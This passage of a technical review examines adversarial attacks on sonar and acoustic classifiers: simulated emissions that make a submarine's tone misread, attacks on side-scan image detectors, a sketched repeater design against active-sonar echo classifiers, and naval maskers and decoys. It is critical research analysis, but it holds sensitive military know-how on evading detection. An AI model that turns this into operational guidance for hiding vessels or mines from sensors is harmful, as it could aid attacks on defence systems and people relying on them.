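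The saving would be greater in a realistic sea, where the team expects that a single solve could take several hours on specialised hardware. Neural networks might shorten that solve. Omeke and colleagues report that networks that incorporate the single-frequency form of the wave equation can predict sound fields accurately with a hundredth of the training data that purely data-driven networks need. However, such networks have trouble with high frequencies.

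### The experiment and its results

The simulated water is a square 100 metres on each side, and sound travels through it at 1,525 metres per second. The submarine emits a single pure tone at one of 80 frequencies, spaced 10 Hz apart from 10 to 800 Hz. Tones up to 400 Hz count as hostile and higher ones as benign. The emitter can use frequencies from 100 to 6,000 Hz, but 6,000 samples per second can only represent frequencies up to 3,000 Hz, so the upper limit has no effect.

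The three networks, Inception V3, GoogLeNet and VGG-19, had already been trained to classify 1.2 million photographs. Bassett and colleagues retrained only the networks' final layers, using 3,200 noisy spectrograms of simulated tones. They then tested each network on 800 more spectrograms, ten per frequency, and computed a separate emission for each spectrogram the network classified correctly.

| Network | Accuracy without emitter (%) | Accuracy with emitter (%) | Seconds per gradient, usual method | Seconds per gradient, new method |
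|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception V3 | 97.75 | 0 | 13 | 0.15 |
| GoogLeNet | 97.50 | 0 | 13 | 0.11 |
| VGG-19 | 95.88 | 0.125 | 13 | 0.14 |

Only one of 2,329 attacks failed. In one successful attack, the submarine emitted a 260 Hz tone, which Inception V3 classified as hostile with 99.0% confidence. An interfering emission with about a tenth of the tone's amplitude reduced that confidence to 0.01%. In another, an emission nearly 20 times weaker than a 70 Hz tone reduced GoogLeNet's confidence from 95.7% to 0.01%. The spectrograms before and after the attacks look almost the same.

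The classifier had only two classes, so every error produced the label the attacker wanted. But half the test tones were benign, so about half the attacks made a harmless source look hostile, which would not help a submarine. The classifier also had no class for empty water. The attack made a low tone look like a higher one, which is easier to interpret as a change of identity than as a disappearance.

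The strength of the emissions is less certain than the success rate. The team set no upper limit on amplitude. It checked for success every ten steps, stopped the search at the first success, and allowed at most 100 steps. The paper reports that many emissions were much weaker than the submarine, but it doesn't give their distribution, so some of the successes may have needed a loud emitter. On the other hand, the two examples went far beyond the point where the label changed, so the team might have found weaker emissions that still worked if it had checked more often.

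### Why such a weak sound was enough

The emitter can't have erased the submarine's tone in either example, because it was far too weak in the first and 70 Hz was outside its allowed band in the second. Most of the effect must have come from quieter parts of the spectrogram.

A pure tone leaves much of the spectrogram almost empty. With the team's 64-sample window, a steady 260 Hz tone is roughly 50 decibels weaker at 700 Hz than at its own frequency. The simulated noise doesn't fill the empty bands, because its strength in each band is proportional to that of the submarine's received sound. The team chose this rule to make the noise weaker at high frequencies, as it would be after travelling through water. But it also makes the noise faintest where the submarine is faintest, so a small emission can change the spectrogram there by many decibels.

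A real submarine produces broadband noise as well as tones, and the sea's background noise doesn't fade with the submarine's signal. Both would raise the level in the quiet cells. An emitter would then need more power to have the same effect, so the figures of 10 and 20 times weaker could be much too favourable to the attacker.

The attacker also knew the noise in advance. The team computed each emission for one spectrogram that already included the noise, so the emission could oppose the noise in one cell and reinforce it in the next. At sea, an attacker could learn the noise at the detector only after it had arrived, if at all. The paper reports no test of how often each emission still worked with fresh noise, and no control in which the emitter plays random sound of the same strength.

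The networks were probably easy targets. A simple program could find the loudest frequency over the full second and classify the submarine as hostile if that frequency was 400 Hz or below. This program would do well on the same task, and an emitter ten times weaker than the submarine couldn't fool it, because the submarine's tone would still be the loudest. The spectrogram therefore still contained the information needed for the right answer, and the attack exploits how these networks process it. Real ship types can't be told apart by such a simple rule, so a navy can't avoid the problem by replacing its network with a frequency counter.

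### How far the simulated water resembles the sea

The paper calls the attacks physically realisable, which is true in the limited sense that the emission stays within a frequency band and travels as a wave. But the simulation leaves out the surface and the seabed, so it has none of the multipath described in the previous section.

Without those echoes, sound from a fixed emitter is little more than delayed and weakened when it reaches the detector. To produce a particular perturbation there, an attacker could play it louder and about 46 milliseconds early. The wave equation therefore makes this attack only slightly harder than a digital attack on the waveform. The method needs only the click response, so it could handle a surface and a seabed, but the response would then have to match the real channel.

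The simulated edges return some sound because the boundary condition fully absorbs only waves that strike it head-on. By the standard formula, the echo of the submarine's sound from the nearest edge has a little under a fifth of the direct sound's amplitude. This echo is louder than the emitter in either example, but it is always the same and the attacker's calculation includes it.

The water is also two-dimensional, so each source behaves like an infinitely long line at right angles to the plane, and its sound weakens by cylindrical instead of spherical spreading. A click leaves a fading tail that it wouldn't leave in three dimensions. These differences would change the waveform the attacker needs, but they probably don't explain the attack's success.

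The submarine is at (5, 75), the emitter at (9.75, 68.75) and the detector at (52.5, 12.5), all in metres. The emitter is on the line from the submarine to the detector, a tenth of the way along. It is 7.9 metres from the submarine and 70.7 metres from the detector, so the two sounds weaken almost equally and the emitter gains little from being closer. Both sounds arrive from the same direction, which favours the attacker, because even a detector that could measure bearing couldn't use it to separate them. Nothing moves during the one second of sound, and the emission begins at a known time in the detector's recording. The paper reports results for this arrangement only, although it claims success under various physical conditions.

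The mesh is a more serious problem because its points are too far apart, at about 0.9 metres on average. A mesh needs at least two points per wavelength to represent a wave at all, and a common rule for simple elements like these is about ten. This mesh has ten only up to about 170 Hz. At 800 Hz, where the wavelength is 1.9 metres, it has barely two. The emitter's band runs from 100 to 3,000 Hz, so most of it is above 800 Hz. Sound at those frequencies either dies out near its source or crosses the water as a numerical artefact at the wrong speed.

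At least one of the two examples seems to depend partly on such an artefact. In the 70 Hz example, the paper points to a visible change near 1,150 Hz, where the wavelength is only 1.3 metres. The simulation can't show how much of the emission near that frequency would reach a real detector.

The mesh also distorts frequencies below the limit. By the standard error estimate, a 260 Hz wave on this mesh travels about 4% too fast. Over the 78.5 metres from the submarine to the detector, or 13.4 wavelengths, the error adds up to about half a wavelength.

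The errors don't undermine the result within the simulation, because the networks were trained on tones simulated with the same mesh. But they would probably make the computed waveforms wrong for real water, even in a tank with no echoes. Bassett and colleagues describe the mesh as "fairly coarse" and the experiments as a proof of concept. A finer mesh would be practical, since the method needs only one solve for each detector position.

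### Sounds that work for any input

The team proposes noise-independent perturbations as future work. The only version of the paper dates from February 2024 and is formatted as a manuscript for the *INFORMS Journal on Computing*, but no journal version or follow-up appears to have come out by December 2026.

A universal perturbation is a single change that fools a classifier on most inputs. If $v$ is the change and $\hat{y}(x)$ the label that the classifier gives to input $x$, the requirement is

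$$\Pr_x\big[\hat{y}(x+v)\neq\hat{y}(x)\big]\ge 1-\zeta,\qquad \|v\|\le\xi$$

where $\zeta$ is the share of failures that the attacker will accept and $\xi$ limits the size of the change. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, showed that such changes exist for photographs. Their method goes through a set of images one by one. If the current $v$ doesn't fool the network on an image, the method adds the smallest extra change that does, then shrinks $v$ back to the limit if necessary.

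A single $v$ often worked on networks other than the one used to compute it. The explanation in *Universal adversarial perturbations* is that class boundaries have a similar shape around many images, so a step in one direction crosses many of them.

Researchers have found similar perturbations for sound in digital attacks. In examples published with *Universal Adversarial Audio Perturbations* (2019), a network labels a siren as an air conditioner and drilling as a gunshot, with clips 27 to 34 decibels stronger than the perturbation. In *Black-Box Universal Adversarial Attack on Automatic Speech Recognition Systems*, Reif, Bonasera and colleagues attacked speech recognisers for maritime radio with an evolutionary search, which tries many variations and keeps the ones that work best, without needing the model's gradients.

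Finding a universal sound for a submarine would require averaging over many situations, as described in the previous section, and the wave-equation method is well suited to this. A gradient takes about 0.14 seconds, so averaging over 40 noise samples would take about 6 seconds per step, less than half the time the usual method needs for a single gradient. Averaging over positions would add little computing time, because $Y$ already contains the response to a click anywhere in the water. The team could therefore have tested a more general attack with the same computers and mesh. The emissions would probably have to be louder, since they could no longer be tailored to one noise sample.

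### A loudspeaker that misleads a drone

The closest later acoustic attack is on a flying drone. Shor, Baskin and Bronstein (2025), in *On Adversarial Attacks In Acoustic Localization*, studied a drone that works out its position in a room by listening to its own rotor noise. A ring of microphones picks up the noise and its echoes from the walls, and a Transformer estimates the position. The attacker places one loudspeaker in the room and plays a repeating sound made of sine waves:

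$$a(t)=\sum_k \alpha_k\sin(2\pi kt)$$

The frequencies $k$ lie between 50 and 2,000 Hz and match the drone's cycle, so that the sound's rhythm doesn't reveal it. The attacker chooses only the strengths $\alpha_k$ and uses the same values for every position and orientation of the drone, which makes the attack universal. Because the sound repeats, it doesn't have to arrive at a particular moment, which solves the timing problem.

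As in the submarine study, the attack was white-box and the sound propagation was simulated. Shor and colleagues used neural networks that had learned how sound travels between any two points in a given room, so their simulation did include echoes. They ran up to 100 steps of PGD and limited the emission to half the average amplitude and power of the drone's own sound.

With room coordinates scaled from 0 to 1, the strongest attack raised the average error in an apartment from just under 0.05 to 0.374. In a square room, a system that always output the centre would have an error of about 0.29 in each coordinate, or 0.41 in distance, so the attack left the drone with almost no useful information about its position. The error stopped growing once the emission reached about half the highest amplitude limit.

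In the apartment, a loudspeaker fixed in the centre did about as well as one whose position the attacker optimised, but the optimised position was never far from the centre. In two other rooms, optimising the position helped more when the sound had to be quiet. An attacker at sea can't count on position mattering so little, because distances are much larger and the emitter may be far from the detector.

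Random noise weakened the strongest attack only slightly. At the highest noise level, the error without an attack rose from 0.049 to 0.147, while the error under attack fell only from 0.372 to 0.350. The team recomputed the attack with the noise present, so this is evidence that an attacker can allow for noise of a known kind. It doesn't prove that a sound designed for quiet conditions would still work in a noisy room.

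The targeted attacks worked well for one chosen point in the apartment but had almost no effect for another. With the first point, the drone's position estimate was wrongly shifted there from almost anywhere in the room. Shor and colleagues suspect that this point lies in a part of the room with an unusual shape, where the network is less certain. A submarine crew trying to disguise their vessel as a particular class could face the same problem, with some classes easy to imitate and others impossible.

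The team optimised the sound and measured the error on the same 12,575 samples. The attack had relatively few strengths to adjust, so it probably didn't depend much on individual samples, but the experiment doesn't measure how well it would work at new positions. The attacker also knew the room's acoustics, and the drone's position varied in only two dimensions. The team didn't play the sound through a loudspeaker to a real drone.

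Researchers have gone further with radio. Gazit, Itzhakev and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Adversarial Attacks on RF-Based Drone Detectors*, attacked systems that detect drones by turning their radio signals into spectrograms and analyzing the spectrograms with a neural network. The researchers computed a universal waveform for each class of drone and transmitted it alongside the drone's normal signal. In over-the-air tests with four types of drone, the waveforms reliably reduced detection of the target drone while the system continued to detect the others.

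This is the best evidence that a transmitted signal can fool a spectrogram network outside a simulation. The network's task is similar to a sonar classifier's, but the radio channel is much easier than an underwater one. A drone flying at 15 metres per second shifts a radio frequency by one part in 20 million, while a ship moving at 5 metres per second shifts an underwater tone by one part in 300.

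## Attacks on sonar images and echoes

The attacks described so far add sound to what a passive sonar receives. An active sonar makes its own sound, so an attacker can also change the object or the seabed that reflects that sound. Researchers have made neural networks misread side-scan sonar images almost every time, but they did it by editing the finished images. Nobody appears to have built an object with the same effect, or to have published an attack on the echoes that long-range sonars use to find submarines.

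### How side-scan sonar makes an image

A side-scan sonar travels in a straight line above the seabed and sends short pulses to both sides. Each beam is shaped like a fan, usually 40 to 60 degrees high but only about 0.1 degrees wide, according to *High-Resolution Bathymetric Reconstruction From Sidescan Sonar With Deep Neural Networks* (2022). A pulse therefore reaches only a thin strip of seabed at right angles to the track. Echoes from the near end of the strip return first. The sonar records their strength over time and converts the delay $t$ to a distance $ct/2$, where $c$ is the speed of sound. Each pulse adds one line to the image as the sonar moves along the track.

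*Side-Scan Sonar*, a guide from the US ocean agency NOAA, gives frequencies of 50 to 100 kHz for low-resolution surveys of large areas and 500 kHz to 1 MHz for much more detailed surveys of smaller areas.

An object on the seabed usually appears as a highlight and a shadow. The highlight is the strong echo from its near side. The shadow is the stretch of seabed behind the object that the sound can't reach, as DOSITS's *How is sound used to find objects on the ocean bottom?* illustrates. The length of the shadow reveals the object's height. For a thin upright object, Triton's *TargetPro User's Manual* (2004), written for sonar analysis software, gives the formula

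$$H=\frac{A\,s}{d+s}$$

where $A$ is the sonar's height above the seabed, $d$ the horizontal distance to the object and $s$ the length of the shadow. If the sonar is 10 metres up and an object 38 metres away casts a 2-metre shadow, the object is half a metre tall. At 19 metres, the same object would cast a 1-metre shadow.

Anyone hiding a mine from sonar has to deal with both its highlight and its shadow. A sound-absorbing cover could weaken the highlight, but the mine would still block the sound and cast a shadow. To shorten the shadow, the attacker would have to bury the mine or choose a flatter one.

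### Brightness as a product of three factors

The usual simple model of a side-scan image assumes that the seabed scatters sound equally in all directions, as matt paint scatters light. This is called Lambertian reflection. The brightness of a pixel is then

$$I=E\,\rho\,\cos\theta$$

where $E$ is the illumination (the strength of the sound, including its losses on the way), $\rho$ the reflectivity of the seabed and $\theta$ the angle between the incoming sound and a line perpendicular to the surface. *PhysDNet* (2025) uses this model to train a network that separates real images into the three factors.

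Suppose the sonar is 10 metres above a flat seabed and the sound strikes a point 30 metres away horizontally. The angle of incidence is 71.6 degrees and its cosine is 0.32. If the seabed there tilts 10 degrees towards the sonar, the cosine rises to 0.48 and the pixel becomes about 50% brighter. If it tilts 10 degrees away, the pixel becomes about 54% darker.

Real echoes fit the model only roughly. *Neural Network Normal Estimation and Bathymetry Reconstruction from Sidescan Sonar* (2022) notes that the model can't describe non-diffuse reflection, such as the mirror-like flash from smooth metal, and that many researchers use the square of the cosine instead. *Geometry-Driven Opti-Acoustic Co-Registration and View-Invariant Reflectivity Mapping for Side-Scan Sonar* (2026) adds that the beam weakens towards its edges and leaks into side lobes.

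### An attack on the factors

Ma, Jiang and Yu (2023), in *Lambertian-based Adversarial Attacks on Deep-Learning-based Underwater Side-Scan Sonar Image Classification*, argued that attacks designed for photographs ignore the physics of sonar. Their alternative, the Lambertian Adversarial Sonar Attack (LASA), splits an image into the three factors, changes the factors to increase the classifier's loss, and multiplies them together to produce a new image. The chain rule gives the direction of each change:

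$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial \rho}=\frac{\partial L}{\partial I}\,E\cos\theta,\qquad
\frac{\partial L}{\partial E}=\frac{\partial L}{\partial I}\,\rho\cos\theta,\qquad
\frac{\partial L}{\partial \cos\theta}=\frac{\partial L}{\partial I}\,E\rho$$

LASA multiplies $\partial L/\partial I$, the pixel gradient that FGSM uses, by the other two factors. In a deep shadow, $E$ is almost zero, so changing the reflectivity or the slope there has almost no effect, as on a real seabed.

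The team tested LASA against ResNet-101, a large convolutional network, on a three-class dataset. One attack step reduced accuracy to 7.31%, and repeated steps reduced it to 0.00%. In targeted attacks, the network gave the chosen wrong label 97.03% of the time. Random guessing among three equally common classes would be right a third of the time, so the attack steered the network toward wrong labels rather than just blurring the images. But a targeted attack on a three-class problem has only two wrong labels to choose from, and more classes would probably make some targets harder to reach.

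Ma, Jiang and Yu report that LASA did far better than existing attacks. This alone doesn't prove that the sonar model helped, because adjusting three factors can change a pixel more than adjusting one. For example, raising each factor by 2% makes the pixel 6.1% brighter. A fair comparison therefore has to limit the change in the finished image rather than the change in each factor.

The factors also don't guarantee that anyone could physically create the altered scene. An attacker who can set each pixel's reflectivity independently can produce almost any brightness pattern outside the shadows, as if editing the pixels directly. Whether that pattern could exist on a seabed depends on other limits, such as which materials are available and which slopes fit together.

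### ROSAR and the harbour wall

In *ROSAR*, Aubard, Antal and colleagues (2024) attacked an object detector, a network that marks where things are in an image. They used the attacks to find weak points in a detector of harbour walls and to produce new training images, aiming to make the detector more reliable in bad conditions.

*Knowledge Distillation in YOLOX-ViT for Side-Scan Sonar Object Detection* (Aubard, Antal and colleagues, 2024) describes how the original data were recorded in the Portuguese harbour of Porto de Leixões. A small underwater vehicle followed the harbour walls with a 900 kHz sonar that covered 75 metres on each side. The team cut the recordings into 216 images, each with 500 lines of 4,168 pixels, and shrank them to 640 by 640 pixels for the network. Adding flipped and noisy copies increased the total to 864. The team mixed originals and copies before splitting them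 into training, validation and test sets, so a flipped copy of a test image could have ended up in the training set.

The detector, a version of the YOLOX network, draws boxes around possible walls. Each box has a score for each class and an objectness score, which measures the network's confidence that the box contains something. *ROSAR* uses a small network trained to imitate a larger one, so that it can run on the vehicle's own computer. On video from a separate survey, it detected a wall 96.6% of the time that one was in view, but its boxes were often wrong or badly placed. Its average precision, which accounts for both missed and false boxes, was 0.35 out of 1, even though a box needed only moderate overlap with the true one to count as correct.

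#### Two kinds of permitted change

Aubard and colleagues defined two robustness properties. The first concerns pixel noise. Every pixel $x_i$ may change by up to a fraction $\varepsilon$ of its own value:

$$(1-\varepsilon)\,x_i\le x_i'\le(1+\varepsilon)\,x_i$$

The property holds if no permitted change lowers the box's objectness score below the cut-off or changes the box's class. The test looks for the worst permitted change, although the team describes the changes as random noise.

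The second property concerns lost scan lines. In a storm, the sonar sometimes came out of the water and recorded nothing, which left black lines across the image. In their survey of sonar research, Aubard and colleagues report that the detector missed walls in such images. To imitate this, they choose lines at random and allow the attack to darken the pixels on them:

$$\varepsilon\,x_i\le x_i'\le x_i$$

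All other lines stay the same. A smaller $\varepsilon$ allows a larger change. At $\varepsilon = 0.9$ the attack can remove up to 10% of a pixel's brightness, and at $\varepsilon = 0$ it could turn the pixel black.

#### Searching for the threshold

The team measured how much change the network could withstand before an attack succeeded. Checking every permitted image mathematically would take too much computing for a network this large, so they used PGD. If PGD found no successful attack within two minutes, they treated the network as able to withstand that amount of change. A better attack might succeed where PGD failed, so the measured thresholds are probably somewhat too high.

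A binary search estimates the threshold for each box. For pixel noise, the search starts with the range from 0 to 0.08 and tests the midpoint, 0.04. If the attack succeeds, it tests 0.02, and if that fails, it tests 0.03. Each test halves the range, so five tests narrow it to a width of 0.0025. For the scan lines, the search starts with the range from 0.60 to 1 and narrows it to a width of 0.0125.

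Pixel noise fooled the original network at an average threshold of 0.0107, a change of about 1% in each pixel's value. A pixel with a value of 100 on the usual brightness scale of 0 to 255 would move by one level. The average threshold for the scan lines was 0.9302, so dimming the chosen lines by up to 7% could fool the network.

The team retrained the network on 1,017 images with pixel noise from the successful attacks and, separately, on 1,462 with dimmed scan lines. After 15 epochs (passes through the training images), the average threshold for pixel noise rose to 0.0157, and the median nearly doubled, from 0.0073 to 0.0137. For the scan lines, the average fell to 0.9026, so the network could withstand dimming of almost 10% on average. The paper's headline improvement of 1.85% is the fall in the median for the scan lines, from 0.9544 to 0.9359.

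These gains are small compared with the damage at sea. A lost line is completely black, but the attack in the search could remove at most 40% of a pixel's brightness. A network that passes this test at 0.9 could therefore still miss a wall crossed by black lines. Black lines might also cause little trouble for a network that fails the test, because uniform black is not a pattern chosen to fool it.

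#### What retraining cost

The retrained networks found far fewer walls. The table shows the results after 15 epochs. Each cell gives the percentage of labelled boxes found, the number of false boxes and the average precision.

| Test images | Original network | Retrained on pixel noise | Retrained on dimmed lines | Retrained on patches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 82%, 76, 0.64 | 54%, 15, 0.68 | 53%, 24, 0.64 | 39%, 4, 0.66 |
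| Vehicle at the surface | 59%, 28, 0.60 | 37%, 0, 0.68 | 36%, 0, 0.67 | 30%, 0, 0.65 |
| Storm | 74%, 143, 0.69 | 53%, 32, 0.71 | 56%, 46, 0.70 | 42%, 18, 0.67 |

On clean images, retraining on pixel noise removed 61 false boxes but also lost about 70 of the 248 labelled ones. Aubard and colleagues see the drop in false boxes as a sign of more reliable detection, but for a vehicle travelling beside a wall, missing the wall could be more dangerous than a false alarm.

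Average precision rose slightly in most cases. It can't normally exceed the share of boxes found, yet one network scored 0.68 while finding only 54%. The team probably included less confident boxes in the average precision but not in the 54%. If so, the retrained network still marks many of the missing walls, but with lower confidence, and a lower cut-off might recover some of them.

The missing boxes also make the gain in robustness harder to interpret, because the search tests only boxes that the network detects. If the retrained network no longer detects the faintest walls, which are probably the easiest to attack, its average threshold rises even if the thresholds for all other walls stay the same. Comparing only the boxes that both networks detect would remove this bias. The experiment also lacks a control network retrained for 15 epochs on images with ordinary random noise, so some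 of the improvement might not require training on attacks.

The attack also concentrated on the box with the highest confidence. Another box on the same wall could remain, so an attack that counted as successful in this test didn't always hide the wall. The team lists this as a limitation.

### Patches

An adversarial patch changes a small area of an image by any amount and leaves the rest unchanged. This is a more natural model of a physical attack because someone could place an object on the seabed but couldn't alter the whole scene. With photographs, an attacker can print the patch and put it in front of a camera.

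Aubard and colleagues computed a sonar patch against YOLOv5, a related detector, because the attack software didn't work with YOLOX. They pasted it over the labelled areas to create 151 training images. The paper doesn't report how often the patch fooled either detector. Training on the patched images gave little protection against the other attacks. The average threshold for pixel noise fell slightly, from 0.0107 to 0.0098, although the median rose from 0.0073 to 0.0100.

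The patch method was adapted from research on aerial photographs, where it succeeded 80% of the time. The original included a penalty for colours that a printer couldn't reproduce. A sonar version would need a similar penalty for reflectivities that no available material has, and would have to account for the shadow the patch casts.

### Open data for further tests

The team released its images as *SWDD* (2024), short for Sonar Wall Detection Dataset, under a licence that allows anyone to reuse them with credit. The 5.3-gigabyte collection includes the original images, the video and the attacked images. *SWDD* also has three further sets for testing:

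| Set | Images | Labelled boxes | Frequency | Range on each side | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 148 | 248 | 900 kHz | 50 m | Same mission as the training images |
| Surface | 98 | 153 | 900 kHz | 75 m | Vehicle at the surface in wind |
| Noisy | 551 | 800 | 455 kHz | 100 m | Storm, with lost lines |

Others can repeat the tests on the same images, which is unusually useful for attack research. But every image comes from one harbour and one model of sonar, and the clean set comes from the same mission as the training data. The high detection rate on the clean set may therefore not carry over to another harbour.

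Harbour walls are also much larger than anything an attacker is likely to disguise. A better choice for studying hidden mines would be *Side scan sonar imaging data of underwater vehicles* (2024), an open mine-detection dataset of 1,170 real images taken between 2010 and 2021. There appears to be no published attack on it.

### Could anyone build the computed seabed?

An attacker controls at most two of the three factors in the Lambertian model. The illumination depends mainly on the sonar and the water. The reflectivity depends on the material, which an attacker could change with gravel, metal or foam, and the angle depends on the shape of the surface.

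The required shapes can be small. In the earlier example, with the sonar 10 metres up and 30 metres away, tilting the seabed by just over one degree changes the brightness by 6%. Each pixel in the shrunken Portuguese images covers about 23 centimetres across the track, so a tile of that length would need to rise only 5 millimetres. Someone could make a mat of such tiles, but a thin layer of sand or marine growth could spoil it.

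The slopes also have to form a single surface. *Neural Shape-from-Shading for Survey-Scale Self-Consistent Bathymetry from Sidescan* (2022) calculates the angle at each point from a single map of seabed heights. If an attack chooses each angle separately, the heights along neighbouring lines can diverge, and the steps between them will create new slopes and shadows. An attack that changed the height map would avoid this problem.

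The mat would also look different from the other side. A tile tilted towards one survey line is tilted away from a line on the opposite side, so a pixel that was 6% brighter becomes about 6% darker. This reverses the perturbation, which might even help the classifier. A pattern made from different materials keeps its bright and dark areas, but their arrangement in the image changes. *Geometry-Driven Opti-Acoustic Co-Registration and View-Invariant Reflectivity Mapping for Side-Scan Sonar* reports that real images of the same structure change drastically with survey direction.

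A small area gives the attacker much less influence than a whole image. In the simple classifier with equal weights described in the first section, a coordinated change to all 409,600 pixels of a 640-by-640 image moves the score 640 times as far as a typical random change of the same size. A mat two metres square might cover 150 pixels, which reduces the factor to about 12. A coordinated 1% change to the mat would have no more effect than random variation of 12%. Speckle, the grain that forms when many small echoes reinforce or cancel each other, can easily exceed 12%. A physical attack would therefore need much larger changes than those in *ROSAR*.

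The tools for designing a mat that fools a sonar classifier already exist. *NeuRSS* (2024) fits a map of the seabed to side-scan images and also estimates the sonar's beam pattern and the seabed's reflectivity. An attacker could run a similar calculation in reverse to predict a planned mat's image, then adjust the mat's heights and materials to fool the classifier on average over many tracks and altitudes.

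Radar researchers have faced the same difficulty. *Uncertainty-Aware SAR ATR* (2024), which studies how to detect attacks on radar image classifiers, notes that an attacker would have to break into the radar system to edit pixels. Recent attacks instead simulate a few small reflectors on the target. The sonar equivalent would be a few reflectors attached to a mine, which would be easier to make than a mat with hundreds of exact slopes.

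### Echoes that are not images

Long-range sonars for finding submarines use much lower frequencies than side-scan sonars, and a distant target produces only a short pattern of echoes. A computer first picks out possible contacts, and a classifier then labels each one as a target or clutter, such as a rock.

Kuijf, van Heteren and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of a Machine Learning Approach for Underwater Target Classification*, describe this process in a simulation partly funded by the Dutch defence ministry. The sonar sends out a pulse that sweeps through a range of frequencies. A line of hydrophones separates the returning sound by direction, and a matched filter compares it with the original pulse $p$:

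$$y(\tau)=\int r(t)\,p(t-\tau)\,dt$$

The output is large at a delay $\tau$ where the received sound $r$ contains a copy of the pulse, so a long pulse becomes a short peak. A detector finds the peaks, and the system cuts out a snippet around each one. Each snippet covers 17 degrees by about 154 metres, with values for 17 directions and 1,053 distances. The classifier receives the snippet along with the contact's distance and bearing.

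The simulated targets were air-filled steel spheres 10 metres across, and the clutter was solid granite spheres of the same size. The team varied the water depth, the type of seabed and how the speed of sound changes with depth. They measured performance as the probability that a randomly chosen target scored higher than a randomly chosen piece of clutter, where guessing would give 0.5.

The best classifier, a small convolutional network, scored 0.69 to 0.83 when its training data did not include the test environment's sound-speed profile. Additional training with data from the test environment raised its score to 0.85 to 0.93. Classification was easier over clay seabeds than over sand, because clay absorbs more sound and leaves fewer overlapping echoes. The same change of environment could make a perturbation ineffective if it was designed on a substitute model trained on data from other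 waters.

The network may have used depth as well as material to tell the spheres apart. The steel spheres were at random depths, but the granite ones were always a metre above the seabed. Depth changes the timing of echoes from the surface and the bottom, so the network could have learned to recognise objects near the seabed. If a real classifier learned this shortcut, a submarine could get itself classified as a rock by staying close to the bottom. Kuijf and colleagues could test this by placing both kinds of sphere at the same depths.

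### What an attacker could change in an echo

For an active sonar, the received signal is

$$r(t)=(h_{\mathrm{back}}*g*h_{\mathrm{out}}*p)(t)+(h_a*a)(t)+b(t)$$

where $h_{\mathrm{out}}$ and $h_{\mathrm{back}}$ describe the sea on the way to the target and back, and $g$ is the target's response to a very short click. As before, $a$ is any sound that the attacker adds, $h_a$ its path and $b$ the background. Shape and coatings change $g$, and a repeater supplies $a$.

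A submarine's crew can already alter $g$ by turning. When a 70-metre submarine points towards the sonar, echoes from its bow and stern arrive about 93 milliseconds apart. When it is side-on, they arrive almost together. The classifier has to recognise both patterns, and a crew who knew which one it handled worse could choose a heading that produces it. The effect of a fixed change to the hull, such as angled surfaces that reflect sound away from the sonar, also depends on heading.

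Coatings can absorb part of the sound. A simple absorbing layer works best when its thickness is around a quarter of a wavelength, which is 25 centimetres at 1,500 Hz but less than a millimetre at 900 kHz. Air cavities can make thinner coatings work at low frequencies, usually over a limited band. A coating mostly weakens the whole echo. To create a pattern aimed at one classifier, the designer would have to vary the coating along the hull, and the crew couldn't change it when the navy retrained its network.

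A repeater, which receives the sonar's pulse and sends back an altered copy, is much more flexible. Suppose the sonar emits 220 decibels at one metre and the pulse loses 80 decibels on its way to the submarine, arriving at 140 decibels. If the submarine's echo leaves at 150 decibels, a 150-decibel source can match it. That is ten decibels less than the source in the earlier example, which had to move only half a cubic centimetre of water at 300 Hz.

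The matched filter suppresses most sounds that don't resemble the pulse. A repeater can get past it by sending delayed and scaled copies:

$$a(t)=\sum_j \alpha_j\,p(t-\tau_j)$$

Each copy adds a peak at a distance set by its delay $\tau_j$, with a strength set by $\alpha_j$. The attacker chooses only a few delays and strengths, much like placing scatterers on a radar target, so the search is far smaller than one over all 17,901 numbers in a snippet. The sonar would also process every part of the result as a plausible echo.

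The repeater can't respond before the pulse reaches it. If it sits on the submarine and takes 10 milliseconds to process the sound, its first copy appears 7.5 metres behind its mounting point. It can fill gaps in the later part of the echo but can't change the part that has already left. A repeater closer to the sonar could act earlier, but it might then appear in a different direction. Cancelling the real echo would require the same precise phase control as cancelling a ship's tone.

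As of December 2026, no published study appears to have tested such a crafted perturbation against a classifier of active sonar echoes. The survey by Aubard and colleagues found four papers on adversarial methods for sonar up to 2024: LASA, *ROSAR*, the attack on ship-noise spectrograms by Feng and colleagues, and *Training with Noise Adversarial Network* (Ma and colleagues, 2020), which used computed noise to train a better detector of objects in sonar images. None covers the echoes described here.

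The method in *Adversarial Perturbations of Physical Signals* could be a starting point for attacks on active sonar. The paper suggests using the method with other equations, such as those for radio waves. For active sonar, the wave equation could stay the same, but the simulation would need a reflecting target and a rule that prevents the repeater from transmitting before it receives the pulse.

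Researchers would also need echoes from more targets. *Evolving Deep Neural Network by Customized Moth Flame Optimization Algorithm* (2023) tests its classifier on an active-sonar experiment with four targets and two other objects on a sandy seabed. Holding out one target to test whether the classifier could recognise something new would leave only three targets for training.

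## Decoys and signature emulators

Navies have deceived acoustic torpedoes, mines and sonar operators since the Second World War without using gradients. Most of their devices imitate a target well enough to mislead both people and machines. A few exploit a quirk of one receiver, as an adversarial perturbation does. Imitation takes far more power than a perturbation, but it requires much less knowledge of the receiver and is less affected by conditions at sea.

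### Noise that hides a target

A masker emits loud noise over a wide band. US submarines can eject the NAE Beacon Mk 3, a battery-powered masker that hangs from a float. A passive sonar display shows a target as a line against a quieter background, so raising the background everywhere hides the line. The War Zone's *The Shadowy World Of Submarine And Ship-Launched Torpedo Countermeasures*, written by a retired US Navy sonarman, describes the operator's screen turning one solid colour. Crews often release several maskers with staggered start times because each gets quieter as it loses power.

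The opponent can tell that someone has released a masker, but not where the submarine is going. The masker's noise hides steady tones poorly. Suppose a masker beside the submarine spreads its power evenly over 10,000 Hz. A filter 1 Hz wide admits only a ten-thousandth of that power, a reduction of 40 decibels, but it admits all of a machinery tone. A tone 30 decibels weaker than the masker would still be 10 decibels stronger than the noise in that filter. This helps explain why, according to The War Zone, maskers don't reliably hide a submarine from a torpedo's narrowband search. They don't reliably hide it from active sonar either.

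Some Western warships carry Prairie-Masker, a system that releases air bubbles around the hull and propellers so that the ship sounds like rain on passive sonar. A neural classifier with a class for natural noise might make the same mistake as a human listener, even if the ship's crew knew nothing about the classifier.

### Decoys towed behind a ship

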